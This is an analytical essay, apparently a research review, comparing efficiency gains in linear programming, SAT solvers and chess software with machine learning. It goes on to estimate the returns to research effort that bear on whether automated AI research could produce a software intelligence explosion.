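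Two reviews from 2026 do not settle whether the pace is falling. Ho thinks that progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, but he does not know how fast it was before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a single rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gives most weight to the fall in inference compute. He also notes that researchers have used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. However, a single rate cannot show whether the later gains were smaller.

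Byrnes's tenfold figure for the core learning algorithm is also a single total for 2018 to early 2026. Progress on the algorithm could have slowed considerably, and none of these comparisons would show it if better data and reasoning had made up the difference.

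## Linear programming, SAT solving and chess

The record for language models is too short to show whether efficiency gains are shrinking, but in older branches of computing, programmers have timed successive versions of the same kind of software for decades. Linear programming finds the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost of an adequate diet, when the quantity is a weighted sum of the unknowns and each constraint limits such a sum. In mixed-integer programming, some of the unknowns must also be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline buys. SAT (satisfiability) solvers determine whether some assignment of true and false values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

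### A field that seemed finished by 1985

George Dantzig proposed the simplex method for linear programs in 1947. The allowed answers form a many-sided shape, and the method moves from corner to neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. According to Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), an early diet problem with 77 unknowns took 120 days of human labour. Oil companies were using computer versions by about 1960. In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers wrote the solvers in the instructions of particular machines to make them as fast as possible. By the mid-1980s, most specialists thought the simplex method had little room left for improvement.

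In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar published a rival method that cuts through the inside of the shape instead of following its edges. His paper revived interest in linear programming, and developers improved the simplex method too. Bixby, who later headed the solver company Gurobi, tested versions of the commercial solver CPLEX. On the same machine, the 2004 version was about 3,300 times faster than the 1988 version. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months for 16 years, the same pace that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers.

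Much of this progress came from implementing an old method better. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a production-planning problem with about 1.6 million unknowns. On the same computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59 seconds. All three used Dantzig's original simplex method. The 2003 version was about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version, although Bixby presumably chose the example because it was striking.

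This burst began almost 40 years after Dantzig's proposal, in a field with paying customers and carefully tuned code, so it can't have come from people taking an interest in efficiency for the first time. Still, some of the gain came from ideas that had been available but underused. One variant of the simplex method dates from 1954, but until about 1990 solvers used it almost only to re-solve problems after a small change. It later became one of the two fastest general methods.

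### Linear programming after 2004

For *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran solvers from the start and end of that period on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. They measured the hardware gain separately by running the same code on an old Pentium III and on the modern computer. The table shows their results beside Bixby's, with yearly rates calculated from the totals.

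| Problem | Period | Software gain | Software gain a year | Hardware gain | Hardware gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 66 per cent | 1,600-fold | 59 per cent |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 12 per cent | 20-fold | 16 per cent |
| Mixed-integer | 1991–2007 | 29,530-fold | 90 per cent | No figure | No figure |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 22 per cent | 20-fold | 16 per cent |

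Progress in linear programming slowed sharply. Extending Bixby's trend from 2004 would have predicted another 3,300-fold gain by 2020, but the measured gain over an even longer period was ninefold. However, the specialists of 1985 did not foresee the first 3,300-fold gain.

The two studies used different test problems, and Bixby followed one company's product while Koch and colleagues took the best of several. These differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 66 to 12 per cent. Although Bixby sold solvers, he wrote in 2012 that the standard methods for linear programs had essentially not improved since 2004. Koch and colleagues also think their choice of linear programs probably favoured the new software.

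A shortage of ideas is one explanation for the slowdown, and slower hardware progress may be another. Bixby writes that computers in the 1960s stored data on tape, which forced solvers to search in an inefficient order. He also writes that larger machines made previously unworkable ideas practical, and Ho and colleagues draw the same conclusion from his account of the years around 1990. If faster machines make new methods worth using, the end of rapid growth in processor speed would have slowed progress in software too.

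### Thirty years of unused theory

Mixed-integer solvers first ignore the whole-number requirement and solve the remaining linear program. If the answer is to buy 3.5 aircraft, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most three aircraft and another with at least four, then repeats the process on each. It abandons any branch that can't beat the best whole-number answer found so far. Each branch requires solving another linear program, so faster linear programming helps, but reducing the number of branches helps even more.

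From the mid-1960s to the late 1990s, mathematicians published many ways to do that. One was to add cutting planes, which are extra limits that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. In the 1980s, two groups modified commercial solvers to show that such methods worked on real problems. But the companies that sold these solvers kept the basic search methods of the 1970s, and their products became faster only because computers and linear programming did.

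In 1998, the developers of CPLEX set out to include as many of the neglected ideas as possible. The new version was more than ten times faster than the previous one, the largest improvement in Bixby's record. He labels it "Mined Theoretical Backlog" in his slides. This is the closest parallel in these fields to the view that the 2012 gain was a one-off, because the speedup was already possible with existing knowledge and came from a change of attitude.

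It also shows that slack can persist in a commercial field for decades. Bixby blames the solvers of the 1970s, which worked well enough to discourage anyone from replacing them. Customers wanted faster solvers throughout, but companies still didn't use what mathematicians already knew.

### Did mixed-integer programming slow down too?

Much of the fall from 90 to 22 per cent a year in the table comes from how the researchers calculated the averages, so it is weaker evidence of shrinking gains than it looks. Bixby compared each version of CPLEX with the next and multiplied the results. Each comparison used only problems that at least one of the two versions could solve, so the set of problems changed at every step.

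Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. The second version of a solver is 100 times faster than the first on the easy problem, but neither version can solve the hard one. The third version takes as long as the second on the easy problem and solves the hard one in a hundredth of the time limit. Bixby's method gives a 100-fold gain for the first step, because only the easy problem counts, and a tenfold gain for the second, the geometric mean of 1 and 100. Multiplying the two gives a 1,000-fold gain, but comparing the first version directly with the third gives a 100-fold gain on each problem.

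Koch and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that Andrea Lodi made such a direct comparison between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX and found a gain of only 68-fold, against Bixby's 29,530-fold. Lodi's figure is surely too low, because the older version failed to solve 85 per cent of the problems within the time limit, and counting those problems as if they had been solved at the limit understates how slow it was.

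Koch and colleagues avoided this difficulty by reporting the 50-fold gain only for the 105 of 339 problems that both generations of solvers could finish within a day. They also calculated how the result would change if unsolved problems were counted as taking the full time limit, as they were in Lodi's comparison.

| Comparison | Period | Time limit | Gain | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, version by version | 1991–2007 | 8.3 hours | 29,530-fold | 90 per cent |
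| Lodi, first version and last | 1991–2007 | 8.3 hours | 68-fold | 30 per cent |
| Koch and colleagues, old and new | 2001–2020 | 1 hour | 37-fold | 20 per cent |
| Koch and colleagues, old and new | 2001–2020 | 24 hours | 335-fold | 34 per cent |

Lodi's 30 per cent lies between the two later figures, and his time limit lies between the two later limits. Measured in similar ways, then, progress in mixed-integer programming shows no clear slowdown. But the test problems differ, and Koch and colleagues warn that solver companies had tuned their recent products to these problems.

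Comparisons of successive CPLEX versions give more support to a slowdown in progress after the late 1990s. Koch and colleagues cite a 12-fold gain between the 1997 and 2002 versions, or 64 per cent a year, and a 4.7-fold gain from 2002 to 2012, or 17 per cent a year. The first period includes the release that used the old theory. This pattern of fast and then slower gains resembles the one-off path. The 2002 to 2012 figure is again an underestimate, because the older version ran out of time on a quarter of the problems.

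Bixby's later figures suggest a milder decline. The first version of Gurobi, in 2009, was about as fast as the CPLEX of 2007, and by 2015 Gurobi had become 38.6 times faster. That is a gain of 58 per cent a year from 2007, compared with 90 per cent a year before then. Bixby had a commercial reason to show large gains, as Hernandez and Brown point out. His results also depend on the test used. He put the gain from the first to the fifth version of Gurobi at 16.2-fold in 2012 but 12.8-fold in 2015.

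### New problems become solvable

A speed-up measured on problems that old software could already solve leaves out the problems that have since become solvable, which customers may value most. Of the 240 problems in a 2017 collection, 149 could not be solved within a day by any solver from around 2001, even on a modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. According to Koch and colleagues, a better algorithm typically makes a problem solvable first, then software and hardware both make it faster to solve, and once it is easy, only hardware helps.

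This history fits OpenAI's account of AI research, in which gains on any one capability shrink while new capabilities keep appearing.

Gains are also much larger on hard problems than on average ones. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became 12 times faster on average but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Solving linear programs became 2.3 times faster between 1997 and 2001, but solving the largest ones became more than 20 times faster. These gains grow with the size of the task, as does the Transformer's advantage over older networks.

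Koch and colleagues expect diminishing returns. Each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than earlier ones did, and faster computers make few unsolved problems solvable. But they also report significant improvements in every new release. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes the gains in mixed-integer programming to decades of small improvements rather than any single technique.

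### Old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared software and hardware directly. They ran three old and three new solvers on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, and counted how many of 200 problems each solved within 15 minutes. Every solver had 512 megabytes of memory, a typical amount for about 2002.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
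|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

Two decades of better software alone raised the number of problems that at least one solver could finish from 87 to 124, and two decades of better hardware alone raised it by the same amount. The new solvers on the old computer finished slightly more problems on average (94) than the old solvers on the new computer (80).

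The two improvements together added 111 solved problems, more than the 74 obtained by adding their separate effects. New solvers exploit new hardware. MapleSat19, which won a solver contest in 2019, solved the most problems on the modern computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines. A test on an old computer would therefore miss part of the progress in software.

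SAT solvers also improved in a large burst early in the record. In the early 1990s, solvers guessed a value for one variable, followed the consequences and backed up when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, researchers added clause learning, in which the solver records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written simple versions of both kinds of solver. On the 2019 computer, his version of the older kind solved 4 of the 200 problems, and his clause-learning version solved 98.

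Among later solvers run on the same computer, siege from 2003 solved 93 of 200 problems, MiniSat from 2008 solved 178 and MapleSat19 solved 195. The smaller gain after MiniSat is only weak evidence that progress slowed, because just 22 problems were left to solve. Counts of solved problems also can't be converted into a yearly speed-up to compare with the one for linear programming.

### Chess and the share due to software

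A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches, so a faster computer lets it look further. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), the survey that Cotra considered for her forecast, compared the contributions of hardware and software to progress. According to Dorner's summary, hardware accounted for about half of the progress in several fields, including chess, Go and physics simulations.

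By Koch's and Bixby's figures, software supplied similar shares of the doublings in linear programming speed, 52 per cent from 1988 to 2004 and 42 per cent from 2001 to 2020. Software and hardware thus slowed together. This fits the idea that growth in computing power encourages better algorithms, but a single slowdown could easily be a coincidence. For mixed-integer programs, software's share from 2001 to 2020 was 57 per cent.

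Software's share of the speedup need not be close to half. Bixby estimated that mixed-integer software from 2015 running on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software running on a 2015 computer.

### How closely machine learning resembles these fields

Developers had been working to make solvers faster for decades before most of these measurements began, so the large gains count against the assumption that a mature field has only small improvements left. The dispute about 2012 concerns the gains a field makes when it first receives attention, and the solver records do not show how much of the gain in image classification came from earlier neglect.

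The goals also differ. A linear program has a best value, so once a solver finds and proves it, developers can reduce only the time or memory it needs. Machine-learning researchers can always aim for a better model, and they have used much of their efficiency gain to do so. Their field is more likely to keep producing new capabilities that are inefficient at first and that later work can improve. Training compute has also continued to grow several-fold a year, whereas the hardware gain in Koch's study was only 16 per cent a year. If more computing power makes more algorithms worthwhile, machine learning has had better conditions for continued progress.

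Another difference is that machine learning moved to graphics chips around 2012, while linear programming, a much older field, was still making that move after 2020. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used the chips. Solvers work with tables that consist almost entirely of zeros, and the chips handle such tables poorly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that researchers have since begun to use graphics chips effectively for linear programs.

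*An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several solvers launched by Chinese companies since 2019, and some already rank among the best in standard tests. This suggests that a well-funded team can reproduce decades of improvements within a few years. But catching up is weak evidence of how hard the next improvement is.

Mathematical programming is an unusually successful example. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field where measured progress in algorithms had been greater over a comparable period, whereas Sherry and Thompson found that about half of all algorithm families had barely improved. Forecasting from linear programming alone would therefore overestimate progress in a typical field, even after allowing for the slowdown in linear programming.

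## Estimates of the returns to research effort

Linear programming has improved much more slowly since 2001 than image classification has since 2012, but the number of people working on linear programming has also grown much more slowly. Economists judge how hard improvements are to find by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, which gives the returns to research effort, *r*. Published estimates of *r* for machine learning are mostly a little above 1, so excluding even a modest one-off gain from the data can bring *r* below 1.

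### The model behind the estimates

Most estimates use a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of *A* = θ · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

- *A* is efficiency.
- *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers double the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, they raise it only 1.4-fold, because they partly duplicate one another's work.
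- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. The ratio λ/β, or *r*, then equals the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *R*. If a field's research staff and its efficiency both double every year, *r* is 1. If efficiency doubles twice a year while staff doubles once, *r* is 2.

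Returns can diminish even when *r* is high. At an *r* of 1.4, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the one before, and at 0.7 it takes about 2.7 times as much. For machine learning, Erdil and colleagues assume that β is positive, which means that the gain per unit of effort shrinks. Their estimates therefore measure how fast it shrinks but cannot test whether it does.

### Why it matters whether *r* exceeds 1

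Much of the interest in *r* comes from asking what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Greater efficiency would then increase research effort, because the same chips could run more AI researchers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs.

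If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. By that arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so some physical limit would have to stop this first.

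Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. The slowing case has an *r* of about 0.6 and the accelerating case an *r* of about 1.7. Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, because AI progress speeds up through better software alone.

An *r* below 1 could still allow fast progress for a while. If the first doubling of efficiency took a month and *r* was 0.7, efficiency would rise about 30-fold (five doublings) in a little under a year. If *r* was 3 instead, the fifth doubling would take less than five days.

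### Estimates for five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), SAT solvers, linear programming and a chess program.

| Field | Period | Estimate of *r* | Range | Growth of efficiency divided by growth of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
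| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.4 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, except for chess, where Tadepalli calculated a 95 per cent interval from the reported error.

For every field except chess, the researchers measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. The last column implies that this number doubled about every 13 months in computer vision and every nine and a half years in linear programming. Efficiency took about eight times as long to double in linear programming as in computer vision, but the two estimates of *r* overlap widely. The slow recent progress in linear programming may therefore be due more to slow growth in research than to a shortage of ideas.

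Each estimate except the one for chess is based on a single average rate of progress. The researchers started from a deliberately vague assumption, a 90 per cent range for *r* of about 0.03 to 37, and used that one number to narrow it. For computer vision, the number was Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time, which assumes constant progress. The resulting estimate of *r*, 1.44, therefore can't show whether *r* was high in the first years after 2012 and lower later, as we would expect if the gain was a one-off.

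The SAT figure is the least reliable. The researchers assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, because Fichte and colleagues had found that software contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. But that comparison counted solved problems and did not measure speed.

### A jump in the chess record

Chess has much better data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the playing strength of successive versions of Stockfish, a free chess program. They converted playing strength into computing efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform.

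Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and the number of tests 23 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, but when the researchers fitted the whole formula to the daily data, they got 0.83, about a third as much. The division works well only when both growth rates have been steady for a long time, or when λ is large, and neither was true of Stockfish. The fit also put β at 0.48, with an error of 0.07, which makes chess the only software case here in which the data themselves suggest that improvements were getting harder to find.

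Much of Stockfish's progress came in a single jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues used a version of the model that allows for such jumps, because a model with only small random fluctuations can give biased results. Even so, jumps as large as the one in 2020 were rare in their simulations of the fitted model. Their estimate for computer vision uses a model without jumps, although image classifiers also improved in bursts.

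The same researchers found a more basic problem in data for the United States economy, which provided only weak evidence that measured research effort affected productivity at all. Productivity grew 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort grew 5.15 per cent a year, which gives an *r* of about 0.27. An estimate of *r* can look precise even if the analysts have measured the wrong kind of research.

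### Newer estimates for three branches of AI

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates that measured research effort by the number of papers. Their central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli gives Ho and Whitfill's intervals as 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision (central value 1.26) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models (central value 1.89). Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

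Ho and Whitfill consider the data poor. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections used in the Transformer, which came from work on images. Their data on progress consist of average rates, so they had to assume a constant pace, although reasoning models may have sped it up. They also doubt that a formula made for economies growing by a few per cent a year still holds when research effort grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

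Forethought estimates a wider range for *r*, about 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson start from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and add a rough one for algorithms in general. The median rate of improvement for these algorithms on large problems was 28 per cent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew about 7 per cent a year, which gives an *r* of 4. They then allow up to a doubling for improvements made after the main training run and perhaps another for new capabilities. These adjustments rest largely on judgement and account for much of the upper part of the range.

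### Taking a one-off gain out of the estimate

The estimate of *r* is sensitive to one-off gains. Suppose that a factor of 4 in the 44-fold gain in image classification came from clearing slack, which leaves an 11-fold gain. Because *r* counts doublings, the gain falls from 5.5 doublings to 3.5, so 63 per cent of the growth remains. An *r* of 1.4 then falls to about 0.89. A one-off gain of about threefold would be enough to lower *r* to 1.

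This example is illustrative, because the 1.4 comes from the nine-month halving time, which implies about 13 doublings in ten years, rather than from the 44-fold measurement. The table compares the example with two calculations that each use a single measurement of efficiency. Both calculations assume that research effort doubled every 13 months, as the estimate for computer vision implies.

| Measurement of efficiency | *r* with all gains | *r* without a fourfold one-off gain | One-off gain that would bring *r* to 1 |
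|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative mixture | 1.4 | 0.89 | 3-fold |
| Halving every nine months, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 14-fold |
| Halving every 16 months, 2012–2019 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Already below 1 |

If image classifiers improved at the faster measured rate, *r* stays above 1 unless the one-off gain was very large. At the slower rate, *r* is below 1 even if none of the gain was slack. The disagreement over this rate therefore matters at least as much as the disagreement over slack.

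Removing large gains after the fact is also risky, because it biases *r* downwards if such gains recur. Suppose that efficiency doubles three times in a burst every third year, while research effort doubles once a year. Over six years, efficiency and effort each double six times, so *r* is 1. An analyst who dismisses the first burst as a one-off counts only three efficiency doublings and estimates *r* at 0.5. Keeping a gain that will never recur biases *r* upwards, and this error is especially likely when the data start just as a burst begins.

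For language models, the estimate of *r* depends heavily on this choice. The estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 amounts to 14.4 doublings. If that gain corresponds to an *r* of 1.89, leaving out the Chinchilla correction reduces *r* to about 1.6, and leaving out the Transformer as well reduces it to about 0.5. The correction can plausibly be left out because it cannot be repeated, but a forecaster who also leaves out the Transformer is assuming that researchers will not find another design as good.

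### Which research counts as effort

Miscounting research effort can also cause errors in estimates of *r*, but only if the research analysts miss grows faster or more slowly than the research they count. If they miss the same share every year, measured effort still grows at the true rate, so the estimate of *r* doesn't change.

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of *r* for OpenAI falls when compute is counted as a research input. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, and Ho and Whitfill put the growth in efficiency at about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an *r* of about 1.3. But researchers also need compute for experiments, and OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third lowers *r* to slightly under 1.

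Estimates of *r* can also be too low because they leave out university research that companies use. Staff and computing power at universities have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth of effort and raise *r*. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow about 23 per cent a year, compared with about 140 per cent at the leading laboratories. For the same growth in efficiency, the wider count gives an *r* of about 4.4 and the narrower one about 1.07. Erdil and colleagues point out that such differences are largest in new fields, where a small group of specialists can grow quickly.

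### Would *r* stay the same without more chips?

All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing, whereas a software intelligence explosion would, by definition, happen without that growth. Forethought suggests that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware because nobody had designed algorithms for that scale. With a fixed supply of chips, this source of gains would disappear. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range for *r* from 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

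The recurring-series reading needs the same qualification, since past gains may be a reasonable guide only while computing power continues to grow.

Ho and Whitfill make a larger adjustment. If compute supplies two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, more researchers can raise only the remaining third. In their model, this divides *r* by three, so all their estimates fall below 1. The values of 1.26 and 1.89 become about 0.4 and 0.6.

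Eth and Davidson suggest ways to work around the shortage of compute. With more efficient training, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers may also be able to predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The evidence on how well labour can replace compute is contradictory. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found labour can easily replace compute if one counts all research compute, but not at all if researchers need experiments as large as the leading training runs.

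### The debate in 2026

Tadepalli argues that returns should diminish because each idea can be found only once. His examples of easy gains already used up are removing duplicated training text and the Chinchilla correction. The argument explains why β should be positive, but *r* need not fall, because a steady *r* already allows for each doubling to take more work than the last. The papers he cites for both gains date from 2022, so researchers were still finding easy improvements ten years after AlexNet. This counts against the idea that the easy gains were all made at once around 2012.

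His own estimate divides efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by the growth of staff at leading laboratories, which gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to prices from 2024 and 2025, and the other half to three estimates of progress since 2012 or so. A one-off gain early in the period would therefore affect only part of the figure. For example, if a third of the measured efficiency growth in both image classification and language-model training was one-off, *r* would fall to about 0.95, a small change but enough to take it below the threshold.

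Tadepalli also argues that efficiency alone cannot sustain an explosion. AI systems must also take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow the rest. He estimates this second kind of return at 3.45, well above the threshold, though its interval also extends below 1. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all his other inputs together.

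In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take Ho and Whitfill's central values as preliminary evidence that AI research could overcome diminishing returns. They calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They also list obstacles that *r* does not capture, including shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can last three months or more.

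*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that progress cannot head towards infinity on a fixed date unless the time to produce each new generation of AI, including training, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, efficiency may still grow faster and faster, but it stays finite at every date. The usual formula rules out this possibility, because in it any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite within a finite time. Ord also uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β, but the values are otherwise not comparable. For Stockfish, Ord's *r* would be 0.92, while λ/β is 0.83.

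### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on existing data will add little, so they propose experiments. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers would train models with old and new algorithms on old and new text, changing one at a time. If most of the gain came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems might also learn to produce better data. The results would also help show which past gains researchers could repeat, since the prospects for further gains from filtering out duplicates are very different from those from inventing new designs.

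Another experiment would randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and compare how many useful improvements they found. Historical records cannot separate the effect of compute from that of talent, because the best-funded laboratories also attract many of the best researchers. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well, *r* would probably stay about the same without more chips. If they did much worse, the lower estimates of *r* would be more credible, and part of the progress since 2012 would be due to growth in computing power.

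Further experiments would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can keep making progress with cheap experiments. If many fail, or if the best improvements show up only at large scale, new gains depend on ever larger runs. The main difficulty, which Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, is that a test at the scale of the leading models costs as much as training one, so very few organisations could run one.
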